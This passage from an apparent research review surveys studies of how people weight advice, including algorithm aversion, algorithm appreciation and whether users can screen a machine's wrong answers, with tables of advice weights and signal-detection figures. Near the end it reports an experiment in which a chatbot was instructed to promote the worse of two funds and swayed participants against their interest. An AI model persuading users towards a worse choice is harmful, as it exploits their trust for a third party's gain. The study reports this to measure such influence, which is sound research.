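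If participants had adopted the average outright, they would have moved nearly three times as far in the wrong direction. Discounting prevented 63% of the possible movement towards bad advice, but also 54% of the possible movement towards good advice. The nine-point difference is due to screening, and the rest is due to caution that applied to good and bad advice alike.

Yaniv found a similar gap in an experiment with 76 students. The design is close to an ideal test because helpful and misleading advice were equally far from the student's first estimate. Helpful advice was in the direction of the true answer, though it could overshoot it. The table gives the average weights.

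| Student's knowledge | Direction of advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Towards the truth | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Higher | Away from the truth | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Lower | Towards the truth | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Lower | Away from the truth | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Since distance was the same, the students must have had some other sense of which advice was better. Yaniv suggested that they could recall more facts in support of helpful advice. But the difference in weight averaged only about 0.08 for students who knew more and 0.05 for those who knew less. The less knowledgeable students, who most needed advice, gave far advice slightly more weight when it was misleading than when it was helpful.

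#### The cost of rejecting distant answers

People who reject advice far from their own estimate avoid some gross errors but also lose the most useful corrections. In Yaniv's experiment, 48 students received real estimates made by other students. The more knowledgeable half gave distant advice little weight and reduced their errors by only 6%. The less knowledgeable half did not discount advice for being distant and reduced theirs by 27%, though they had more room to improve. The advice was also honest, and the same openness would have hurt them if the advice had been misleading.

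Distance from one's own opinion is also a poor guide to which advice to discount when several opinions are available. In another experiment, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave participants two, four or eight estimates by other students. With four or eight, participants' final answers best matched the result of dropping the one or two estimates furthest from their own and averaging the rest. Dropping the estimates furthest from the group's, or taking the median, would have been more accurate. Participants also kept their first answer in 38% to 40% of cases, although fewer than 5% of first answers were exactly right. This suggests that people using several oracles could benefit from comparing the oracles' answers with one another as well as with their own guess, though this would help less if the oracles made the same mistakes.

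Advice can also change the estimates people compare it with. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt found that people who received advice about some distances between cities made better first estimates of other distances, particularly if the advice was good. They point out that a poor advisor could make these estimates worse if the judge picks up the advisor's tendency to guess too high or too low. The judge would then find the advisor's later errors less surprising.

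#### Advice that people know is useless

People may be unable to disregard advice even when they recognise that it is bad. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt) reports four experiments in which participants moved their estimates towards advice they had been told was useless. The effect remained after the researchers allowed for any deliberate use of the advice. Schultze's 2010 German dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, had already reported that judges could not fully discount useless advice.

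The researchers attribute this to anchoring, with the advice as the anchor. Once people have seen a number, their estimates move towards it even if they have decided not to use it. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that anchoring is better understood as a rule of thumb that sometimes backfires. When valuing a house, it is sensible to start from the price of the house next door because that price is informative. If a number is useless, moving towards it can improve an estimate only by luck.

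The pull of anchoring may be weak, as in Schultze and Chen's rainfall task, where students gave random guesses an average weight of 0.08. But even that weight moves an estimate 16 units if the guess is 200 units away. People may also be reluctant to turn down help, as Harvey and Fischer thought. Treffenstädt explains their reasoning that an advisor who is ignored may stop offering advice, so people adjust slightly to keep the advisor willing. This should matter less with a machine, but anchoring can still occur because it requires only that the person has seen the number.

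#### High stakes

Løhre and Halkjelsvik found that contestants on a Norwegian game show gave advice more weight, on average, than their own estimates, even with large prizes at stake. The prizes went up to 100,000 kroner, or about $10,000, and by the last round the average contestant was playing for roughly a month's salary. Contestants could ask for advice three times, once each from friends or family, from celebrities and from the app players in their home town. They adopted the advice outright 22% of the time and rejected it completely 12% of the time.

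High stakes may not explain why contestants gave advice so much weight. They may have done so because the questions were unusually difficult, or because many of the advisors were in the studio, where ignoring them might have seemed rude. Within the final round, contestants playing for more money gave advice no more or less weight than those playing for less, although with 39 contestants the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. Being able to choose when to ask for advice does not seem to explain the high weight either. Most contestants saved some of their advice until they had to use it or forfeit it, and they gave it about as much weight then as earlier in the game.

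The advice did little good because contestants and advisors tended to err in the same direction. On 117 of the 147 questions with advice, both guessed too high or both too low. A contestant who checked such advice against their own estimate would often have found nothing suspicious.

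## Why do people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human predictions with those of statistical rules, on questions such as who would do well academically or violate parole, and found that the rules did better. Robyn Dawes later gathered evidence that even simple linear formulas beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at predicting graduate students' success. A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies found that algorithms outperformed people by 10% on average. Many professionals still ignored them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions.

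Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey proposed a reason for this reluctance in their earlier paper, *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a detour that turns out to be slower will probably shrug it off, but may stop trusting a navigation device that picks the same detour.

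### Choosing between a model and a person

In the first of the five experiments, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read real applicants' details, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each applicant's eventual percentile rank among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how each applicant had done. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's. The control group had no practice. Everyone then made ten forecasts for money. Before starting, participants chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for all ten, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

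*An example data analysis*, which reworks the original data, gives the number in each group who chose the model:

| What participants had seen | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Their own forecasts | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| The model's forecasts | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Most people were willing to rely on the model until they saw how it performed. Yet its forecasts were more accurate than theirs, off by an average of 22 percentiles in the paid round, compared with 27 for the participants. The model's forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own.

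Across the five experiments, 83% of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments where the two groups could be compared.

The effect also appeared when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so pride in one's own work doesn't fully explain it. It appeared again when people ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, a task in which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. But the effect was sometimes much smaller in that task. In the largest experiment, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% chose it without having seen it perform and 55% chose it after seeing it perform.

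### Why a machine's errors count for more

Participants had some reason to think less of the model after watching it. In the admissions task, people who had not seen its forecasts estimated that about 47% of them would fall within five percentiles of the truth. The model's average earnings imply that only about 18% did. People who had watched the model but made no practice forecasts of their own estimated 28%, which was closer but still too high.

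Participants also overestimated their own accuracy, but seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce their confidence in their forecasts. Those who had seen both their own forecasts and the model's expected, on average, 37% of the model's forecasts to be close, compared with 32% of their own. More than three quarters of them still bet on their own forecasts, so misjudging which was better does not fully explain their choice.

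In Dietvorst and colleagues' data, participants in every group rated the model as more likely than the human to be exactly right. This counts against an older explanation, that people want perfect forecasts and believe only a human could produce one. But participants expected far too much of the model. Those with no practice at the airline task expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly, and it ranked six correctly. Even a good model will disappoint users who start with expectations like these.

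Participants also believed that people are better than models at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This belief is reasonable when the model is a fixed formula, but practice helped these participants little. In the second experiment, 206 people made 15 admissions forecasts with feedback and missed by 29.1 percentiles on average. They missed by 28.6 in the ten paid forecasts that followed.

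Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti in which people accepted a greater risk of very bad forecasts from a human in return for a better chance of very good ones, especially when outcomes were uncertain. The two researchers suggested that people may not dislike algorithms as such. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the airline task, in which participants thought the model had the better chance of a perfect answer. But that task was fairly predictable, so the explanation may still hold for less predictable ones.

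Sunstein and Gaffe, in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, add other causes of aversion that don't depend on seeing an algorithm err, including a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against being judged by an algorithm, and a belief that some human experts know things an algorithm doesn't. The desire for agency is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can give people some control and see whether they use the algorithm again.

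### The freedom to adjust

Dietvorst and colleagues (2016) asked 288 people to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. 32% of participants chose to use the model's forecasts when they could not change them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

People were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In another experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. The share rose to 71% when they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and was still 68% when the limit was 2. People with the 2-percentile limit changed the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. They can hardly have wanted this control in order to correct serious errors, because a 2-percentile adjustment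 cannot correct a 17-percentile error.

The same freedom also made people more willing to use another person's forecasts, raising the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. People seem to dislike committing in advance to any source they know to be imperfect, whether human or machine.

Later work broadly supports the effect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found it again with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Showing some participants how the model used temperature, time of day and other information did not significantly increase the share who chose it. Another replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (2024), only partly confirmed the benefit of adjusting forecasts and reported problems reproducing the earlier results. It found that letting people choose the algorithm used to train the model also reduced aversion,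 but letting them change the model's inputs did not.

### Aversion without a witnessed error

Some studies find that people prefer human advice even when they have not seen the algorithm fail. These studies measure different things, and only some of them show how people use the advice they receive.

The study by Önkal and colleagues (2009) is the closest to the judge-advisor experiments. They measured how far people adjusted stock price forecasts in response to advice, and found that people gave more weight to human experts than to statistical methods. Promberger and Baron (2006) asked participants to imagine being patients and choose whether to follow a recommendation to have an operation. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that participants followed the recommendation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer.

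Longoni and colleagues (2019) mainly measured attitudes, specifically people's willingness to use medical AI, and found resistance among people who thought the AI would overlook what was unique about them. Castelo and colleagues (2019) also relied largely on attitudes. They asked how far people would trust an algorithm with various tasks and found less trust for subjective tasks than for objective ones. These attitudes are weak evidence about use, because a patient may say that a computer could never understand their case and still follow its advice when no doctor is available.

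More recent experiments cast doubt on a general preference for humans. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, note that some earlier studies gave little information about how good the algorithm was, or gave more information about the human. In their first experiment, 211 people imagined investing in the stock market and chose between an expert and an algorithm. The descriptions stated the expected profit from each and whether the investor kept the final say. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average was 3.75, not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. In Antoniou's *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (2025), people evaluated answers to economic questions, including some answers they knew came from an algorithm. Antoniou found no evidence that they favoured the human answers.

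Other experiments have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, so we can't count on people to start out averse to algorithms and therefore check an oracle's answers from the first question. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that experts in a field are often more averse to algorithms than other people are.

### What reduces aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 measured effects from 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion to algorithms. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues single out two such changes for further research: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective.

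Both changes might help an organisation whose staff ignore a good forecasting model. But neither gives the user information about whether a particular answer is right, so they probably lower the user's cutoff for accepting answers without improving the user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Does aversion work as screening?

The 2015 experiments cannot show whether people would have caught the model's worst forecasts, because participants had to choose between the model and a person before they saw any of the paid forecasts. The model's errors were a reason for caution, but participants who switched to their own judgment would have done worse. Over 100 admissions forecasts, a participant would have made about 14 close forecasts, compared with about 18 for the model, and the participant's errors would have been larger.

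One of the 2016 experiments comes closer to testing how well people screen advice. The researchers randomly assigned 818 people to use the model in different ways for ten forecasts. Half had to accept its forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them as much as they liked. People in the last group were in the position of someone reviewing an oracle's answers, since they saw each forecast beside the student's details and could overrule it whenever it looked wrong.

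Participants' final forecasts were significantly less accurate than the model's alone. Accuracy would have improved if they had mostly changed the bad forecasts, and in the right direction. The test was hard because participants had no more information than the model, and much of its error may have been impossible to foresee. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people who know something the model does not may do better.

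Bohlen and colleagues are more hopeful about people's corrections, and suggest that access to a model's predictions helps people find and correct its shortcomings. In their bicycle experiment, 68 of the 280 participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. They may be right, but luck could explain much of this result. Someone who makes small random changes to a model's 20 predictions will quite often end up slightly more accurate than the model, while someone who predicts without seeing them rarely will.

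Rejecting machine advice case by case also leads to errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Both groups failed to follow correct advice about 45% of the time. They did this more often than they followed incorrect advice, so counting only the incorrect advice they accepted would miss most of their errors.

This aversion also depends on users finding out about the algorithm's mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors stay hidden, as when a doctor consults a program that the patient never sees. Users would also be slow to discover errors in an oracle's answers to many questions. If it recommends a material for a bridge, for example, a flaw may take 20 years to appear.

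#### When withdrawing trust is sensible

When a machine's errors are visible and consequential, giving up on it can still prevent serious harm. Suppose its makers say it is right 99% of the time, but two of its first ten answers are wrong. If the claim were true and the errors independent, two or more errors in ten answers would occur about 0.4% of the time. The user has good reason to doubt the claim, and can avoid later errors by no longer using the machine, even without knowing which answers would be wrong.

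Whether to stop using an algorithm after it errs depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer saves an hour of working by hand and a wrong one takes 50 hours to fix. At 99% accuracy the machine saves about half an hour per question on average, but at 95% it adds about an hour and a half, so a modest fall in accuracy is enough to make it not worth using. This assumes that people working by hand make no errors. If they are wrong one time in ten, they make twice as many errors as the 95% machine, and going back to working by hand makes things worse.

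People adjust their trust to a machine's record to some extent. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants relied more on systems they had been told, or had seen, were more accurate. But Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, suggest the adjustment may be weak. They showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and made one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

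Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If the tool kept up the record that participants had seen, the chance to use it would be worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 respectively. Bids therefore fell by 6 cents while the tool's value fell by 20, so participants reacted less to the extra errors than its record would seem to justify. They had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have disliked the risk, which could explain why their bids were low overall. Errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones, although the researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to make the tool seem less predictable.

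Distrust that starts with a visible error also comes too late to prevent that error. A company can survive one bad sales forecast and then drop the model, but a doctor has to catch a fatal drug dose before the patient receives it. Some evidence suggests that people can catch individual errors in familiar work. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes case studies in which managers identified poor statistical forecasts and corrected them, while continuing to use the model. This is much closer to screening than abandoning the model would have been.

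## When do people give a machine more weight than a person?

In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people turned away from a model mainly after watching it make mistakes. Someone who asks a machine a new kind of question usually hasn't seen it make such mistakes. People who haven't seen any often give advice more weight when they believe it came from an algorithm rather than a person, a pattern called algorithm appreciation. The main evidence comes from experiments that Logg and colleagues published in 2019.

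### The same number with two labels

An algorithm's advice is often better than a person's, so people who follow it more closely may be responding to its quality. Logg and colleagues ruled this out by giving everyone the same number and changing only its stated source. They could attribute it to either people or an algorithm without lying because the number was an average of many people's estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

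In the first experiment, 202 people looked at a photograph of a man and guessed his weight in pounds. Everyone then received the advice "163 pounds", one pound below the truth. Some read that an algorithm had calculated this number from earlier participants' estimates, and others read that it was the average of those estimates. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. At those weights, someone who first guessed 143 would move to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one. The algorithm label also raised people's confidence in their answers more.

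The next two experiments used tasks that seem less suited to calculation. In one, 215 people predicted where ten songs would rank on the next *Billboard* chart. In the other, 286 people read about a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable Julia or Mike would find that person. The label made about as much difference as it had in the earlier photograph experiment.

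| Task | Participants | Weight with algorithm label | Weight with human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight in pounds | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Chart positions of songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight, human advice from one participant | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A visual estimate, with the number of contributors stated | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

These results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics to predict the outcome of the matchmaking experiment. They recruited the academics mostly through the mailing list of a society for research on judgment and decision-making. On average, the academics expected people to give a person's advice 0.14 more weight than an algorithm's.

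Each participant in these first experiments saw only one source, so the researchers next tested whether people would still favour the algorithm when a human alternative was also available. They used the photograph again with 154 people. Of these, 102 saw advice from a single source and again gave the algorithm more weight. The other 52 chose between advice from an algorithm and from another participant, and 39 (75%) chose the algorithm.

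#### Appreciation and discounting together

In the experiment with 671 people, the two sources differed in quality as well as in label. Participants read either that the advice came from one person, chosen at random from a pool of 314, or that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of all 314. If everyone is equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5 for one person's estimate and 314/315, or almost 1, for the average of all 314. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34.

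People gave the algorithm more weight than they gave the person, but they fell further short of the best weight for the algorithm, by about 0.66 compared with 0.26 for the person. Logg and colleagues concluded that participants seemed largely insensitive to the quality of the advice.

The label-only design cannot show whether people screen advice, because it compares reactions to the same answer under two labels. In the experiment with the photograph, the advice was nearly perfect, so the extra weight improved people's estimates. If the advice had been 40 pounds too high and people had given it the same weights, someone whose first guess was correct would have moved 18 pounds in the wrong direction with the algorithm label and 12 with the human label.

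### Experienced forecasters

Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 professionals who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated the man's weight. They also forecast the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on the forecasts was the average prediction from a public forecasting tournament, and it was labelled as coming from either people or an algorithm.

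The public gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labeled as coming from a person. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they were not especially averse to algorithms. The professionals were about as accurate as the public when the advice was labeled as human, but less accurate when it was labeled as algorithmic, because the public then relied on it more.

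The accuracy result depends on only three events, so it may not show that the experts were too proud to take good advice. Tesla missed its target and Britain did begin to leave, so the advice on those questions (20% and 54%) was on the right side of 50%. The advice on sanctions was 12%, but the United States imposed them on December 29, so ignoring that advice could have helped. The two groups also differed in more than expertise, since the professionals were older and 67 of the 70 were men.

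If the experts reviewing an oracle's answers discount all of them, they will limit the damage from a bad answer, but the organisation paying for the oracle will lose much of the oracle's value. The organisation may then look for reviewers who are more willing to accept the machine's recommendations.

### Harder questions

People take more advice of every kind when a question is hard. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested whether difficulty also widens the gap in how much people rely on machine and human advice. Across three experiments, 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. They then saw a number labelled as either the estimate of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people.

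In the first experiment, the advice was always correct. On easy photographs, people gave it about 0.11 more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd. The weight was higher on hard photographs than on easy ones, by 0.13 with the crowd label and 0.17 with the algorithm label. Difficulty therefore made people more open to advice from both sources, and slightly more so when it came from a machine.

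In the second experiment, 514 people saw both labels, on different photographs, and clearly favoured the algorithm only on the hard ones. The extra weight for the algorithm on hard questions was a little under 0.04 in all three experiments. Logg and colleagues had found no link between how hard people thought the task was and how much weight they gave the advice, but they had not varied the difficulty.

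The algorithm label also affected what people did before they saw the advice. In the first experiment, people who received algorithmic advice spent less time on each photograph and were more confident in their first guesses, although those guesses were no more accurate. Neither difference appeared on the first photograph, before they had received any advice. If people put less effort into their own estimate because a machine's answer is coming, they have a weaker basis for checking that answer.

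In their third experiment, Bogert and colleagues made half of the advice wrong by doubling the true number. People gave the wrong advice about 0.11 less weight than correct advice when it came from the crowd, and more than 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. They therefore penalized the algorithm's mistakes somewhat more, even though no one told them which answers were wrong.

Distance may explain part of this, since a doubled number will usually be far from a person's first guess. The penalty for bad advice also depended on difficulty, and the reported coefficients suggest that it largely disappeared on hard photographs. If so, people relied most on the machine when its errors were hardest to notice.

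### Why some studies find aversion and others appreciation

The two sets of findings differ most clearly in whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on the algorithm's performance. They point out that people in the 2015 aversion experiments turned against the model only after seeing it perform, though many researchers have cited those experiments as proof that people generally distrust algorithms.

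But seeing a machine make errors does not always turn people against it. Logg and colleagues describe work from the late 1990s by Jaap Dijkstra and colleagues, in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human. Dijkstra found that this preference persisted even after people saw the system make mistakes.

#### The human alternative

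The results also depend on whose estimate the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from the aversion experiments. Before seeing any information about the state they had to rank, participants chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own.

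Participants were equally confident in the algorithm whether the alternative was their own judgment or a stranger's, but they trusted themselves more than they trusted a stranger. In a study that offers only a choice between an algorithm and oneself, some ordinary overconfidence will therefore look like distrust of machines. About two thirds of people still preferred the algorithm to their own judgment, so this difference can explain weaker appreciation of algorithms but not aversion to them.

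People are less likely to favor an algorithm over a human expert than over a stranger. Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary participants, and they acknowledge that people might prefer an expert to either. Such a preference would explain the aversion to machine advice in Önkal and colleagues' study of stock forecasts, where the human advisors were experts.

#### The kind of task

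Another proposal is that people accept algorithms for objective questions and reject them for personal ones. The matchmaking result seems to contradict this because attraction is a personal subject, but participants were predicting someone else's reaction, which is a matter of fact. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues cite, people choosing books, films or jokes for themselves relied more on friends than on recommender systems. People may resist a machine when the answer depends on something particular to them, and not just because the subject is emotional.

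*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and that the task didn't need an answer tailored to the individual. In those cases, they favoured it by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). When either condition was missing, they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations (0.37 to 0.63).

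The larger number for aversion depends on which situations researchers chose to study, so it does not mean that aversion is more common. For oracles, the conditions matter more than the averages. People would consult a very capable oracle about technical or factual questions, such as how a protein folds or whether a design is sound, because they think it knows more than any human and the answer is the same for everyone. The meta-analysis found appreciation under those conditions.

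The meta-analysis's two conditions do not explain every result. In the 2015 experiments, people who had seen the model make mistakes still thought it more likely than a human to be exactly right, and a student's class rank has little to do with personal taste. Both conditions were met, so these people should have chosen the model, but most did not.

#### Real and imagined decisions

Logg and Schlund (2024) proposed that findings conflict because some studies use hypothetical judgments and others use real ones. Some evidence of aversion, such as Promberger and Baron's study of medical advice, does come from imagined situations. But in most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, people made actual estimates and could win money for accuracy.

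Studies of investment advice suggest that this cannot be the whole explanation. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes research by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi, who showed 3,600 Americans forecasts for the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, AI or both together. The participants preferred human expertise, even though their pay depended on their answers.

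Real customers can show a similar preference. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to give its customers investment advice from either AI alone or AI and a human adviser together. Customers found the advice more persuasive when a human was involved, according to HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), which attributes the difference to greater comfort with the decision. The human was a professional in both studies, so the kind of person the machine is compared with may matter more than whether the decision is real.

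### What people say and what moves them

The *Psychological Bulletin* meta-analysis found more appreciation of machines in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. So there is no general rule that people follow machines more than they admit, and some people presumably praise AI without using it.

However, "behaviour" can mean choosing a human advisor over a machine, or changing an estimate after reading the machine's answer. Someone might choose the human whenever possible and still be influenced by a machine's answer when it is on the screen. For the screening reply, whether people change their estimates matters more than which advisor they choose, because the user of an oracle has already received an answer.

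Andreas Kappes's research group at City St George's, University of London, has run investment experiments that compare each person's stated preference for an advisor with how far the advice actually moved them. In an early pair of studies, Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 and then 578 people which kind of advisor they preferred. The participants then played an investment game for money, with advice from either an AI or a human, over 32 rounds in the first study and 26 in the second.

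Research from the university published in 2026 found that people's aversion to AI did not reduce AI's influence on their decisions, according to *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt*, a German-language news report from pressetext.

Surveys regularly find that people distrust machine advice. *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* (Revell, 2026) reports a Gallup study in which most Americans said they trusted human advisers more than AI for major financial decisions, while about 18% used AI tools for financial guidance. Such answers may predict whom people will consult, but the London experiments suggest that they are much less useful for predicting what people will do once an AI has given its advice.

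#### Asking for advice and using it

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports a forecasting experiment with 69 university students. The students played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a grant. They saw advice presented as coming from an "enterprise AI" that the city supplied, a "personal AI" like a consumer chatbot, or a human expert. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand.

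When students saw one source at a time, the fitted weights were 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the human), so the difference is only weak evidence of a preference for the enterprise AI. Averaging each student's weight of advice from the same rounds reverses the order, with 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human.

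The two summaries differ partly because the fitted weight mostly reflects rounds with strong disagreement. Each source also came with different tasks, always in the same order, so the tasks could have produced the differences between sources. All three sources had a substantial influence, but for these reasons the experiment does not show which one people follow most.

In later rounds, the students could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code within eight or ten seconds. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 students never obtained it. These numbers do not measure distrust, because some students tried and ran out of time, and others may not have thought the advice worth the trouble. But they show that a small obstacle can greatly reduce the use of advice that has real influence when it appears automatically.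 In rounds that displayed both AIs' advice from the start, the personal AI's advice had a fitted weight of 0.28, not far below the 0.35 that students gave their own first forecasts.

People who dislike AI may therefore be safer from its mistakes simply because they consult it less. They lose that protection when an employer builds AI into their routine work, or when a search engine puts an AI answer at the top of the page. Their stated distrust is then a poor guide to whether they will resist a wrong answer.

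Even a specific reason to distrust a machine may not weaken its influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every case. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when participants learned that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice.

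## Can people tell a machine's wrong answers from its right ones?

In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot promoted the worse of two index funds to some people and the better one to others. People who can screen advice should follow it much less often when it is wrong. These participants followed wrong advice somewhat less often, but the difference was about as large as their own knowledge of the funds would have produced if they had not scrutinized the chatbot at all.

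### Right and wrong advice about the same choice

Participants paid a fixed amount into a fund in each of six periods. Both funds tracked the same invented index and differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final balance, while fund B took 6 units and 3%. If each payment is x, the final payout is proportional to:

fund A: 0.91 × (x − 2)

fund B: 0.97 × (x − 6)

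Fund A pays out more than fund B on any payment below about 67 units, and fund B pays out more above that, however the index moves. For a payment of 45 units, the formulas give 39.1 for A and 37.8 for B. So for a given payment, one fund was always better, and people could identify it with two short calculations.

| Advice | Chose the better fund | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | – |
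| Chatbot promoting the better fund | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Chatbot promoting the worse fund | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| Human promoting the better fund | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Human promoting the worse fund | 48.8% | 51.2% |

People followed the chatbot 87.2% of the time when it was right and 65.6% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.73. Judging by the group without advice, people who ignored the chatbot would have agreed with it 63.7% of the time when it was right and 36.3% when it was wrong, for a d′ of 0.70. So people who talked to the chatbot were about as good at telling the funds apart as people who had no help. The conversation moved their choices towards whichever fund the chatbot promoted, by 0.79 standard deviations on the d′ scale when the advice was right and 0.75 when it was wrong.

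At these rates, the chatbot would improve people's choices if it were right more than about 55% of the time. The underlying model could easily have done that, since it chose correctly in 99% of 1,000 trials when the researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better. The chatbot gave wrong advice because it was instructed to promote the worse fund, so the experiment is closer to the case of an oracle that gives misleading answers than to one that makes honest mistakes.

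The human advisors earned a commission if the participant chose the fund they were promoting. They used similar arguments to the chatbot but moved people less, whether the advice was right or wrong. Advisors who described themselves as professionals came closer to the chatbot but still had less influence. Greubel and colleagues had a language model rate the conversations, and it rated the chatbot as more persuasive. Those ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference between the chatbot and the human advisors.

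The experiment also suggests why the disclosure about the bank had so little effect. Participants knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which fund would earn it. The disclosure gave them a reason to be wary of the chatbot but didn't help them tell whether its recommendation was wrong.

Participants had little reason to check the advice carefully, since choosing the worse fund would typically have cost them only a few pence. People investing their savings might be more careful.

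### Judging used-car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave each person both right and wrong answers from the same AI, whereas each person in the fund experiment received only one recommendation. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical details and the verdict of GPT-5.1, a multi-modal model (one that can use both pictures and text). Three car experts had independently judged each price, and the researchers selected the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time.

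The table divides all 3,840 decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the participant followed it.

| | Followed the AI | Overrode the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 54.2% | 20.8% | 75% |
| AI wrong | 15.3% | 9.7% | 25% |

Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions. They rejected 28% of its right answers (20.8 out of 75) and 39% of its wrong ones (9.7 out of 25). They therefore accepted about 72% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones, which gives:

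d′ = z(0.723) − z(0.612) = 0.59 − 0.28 = 0.31

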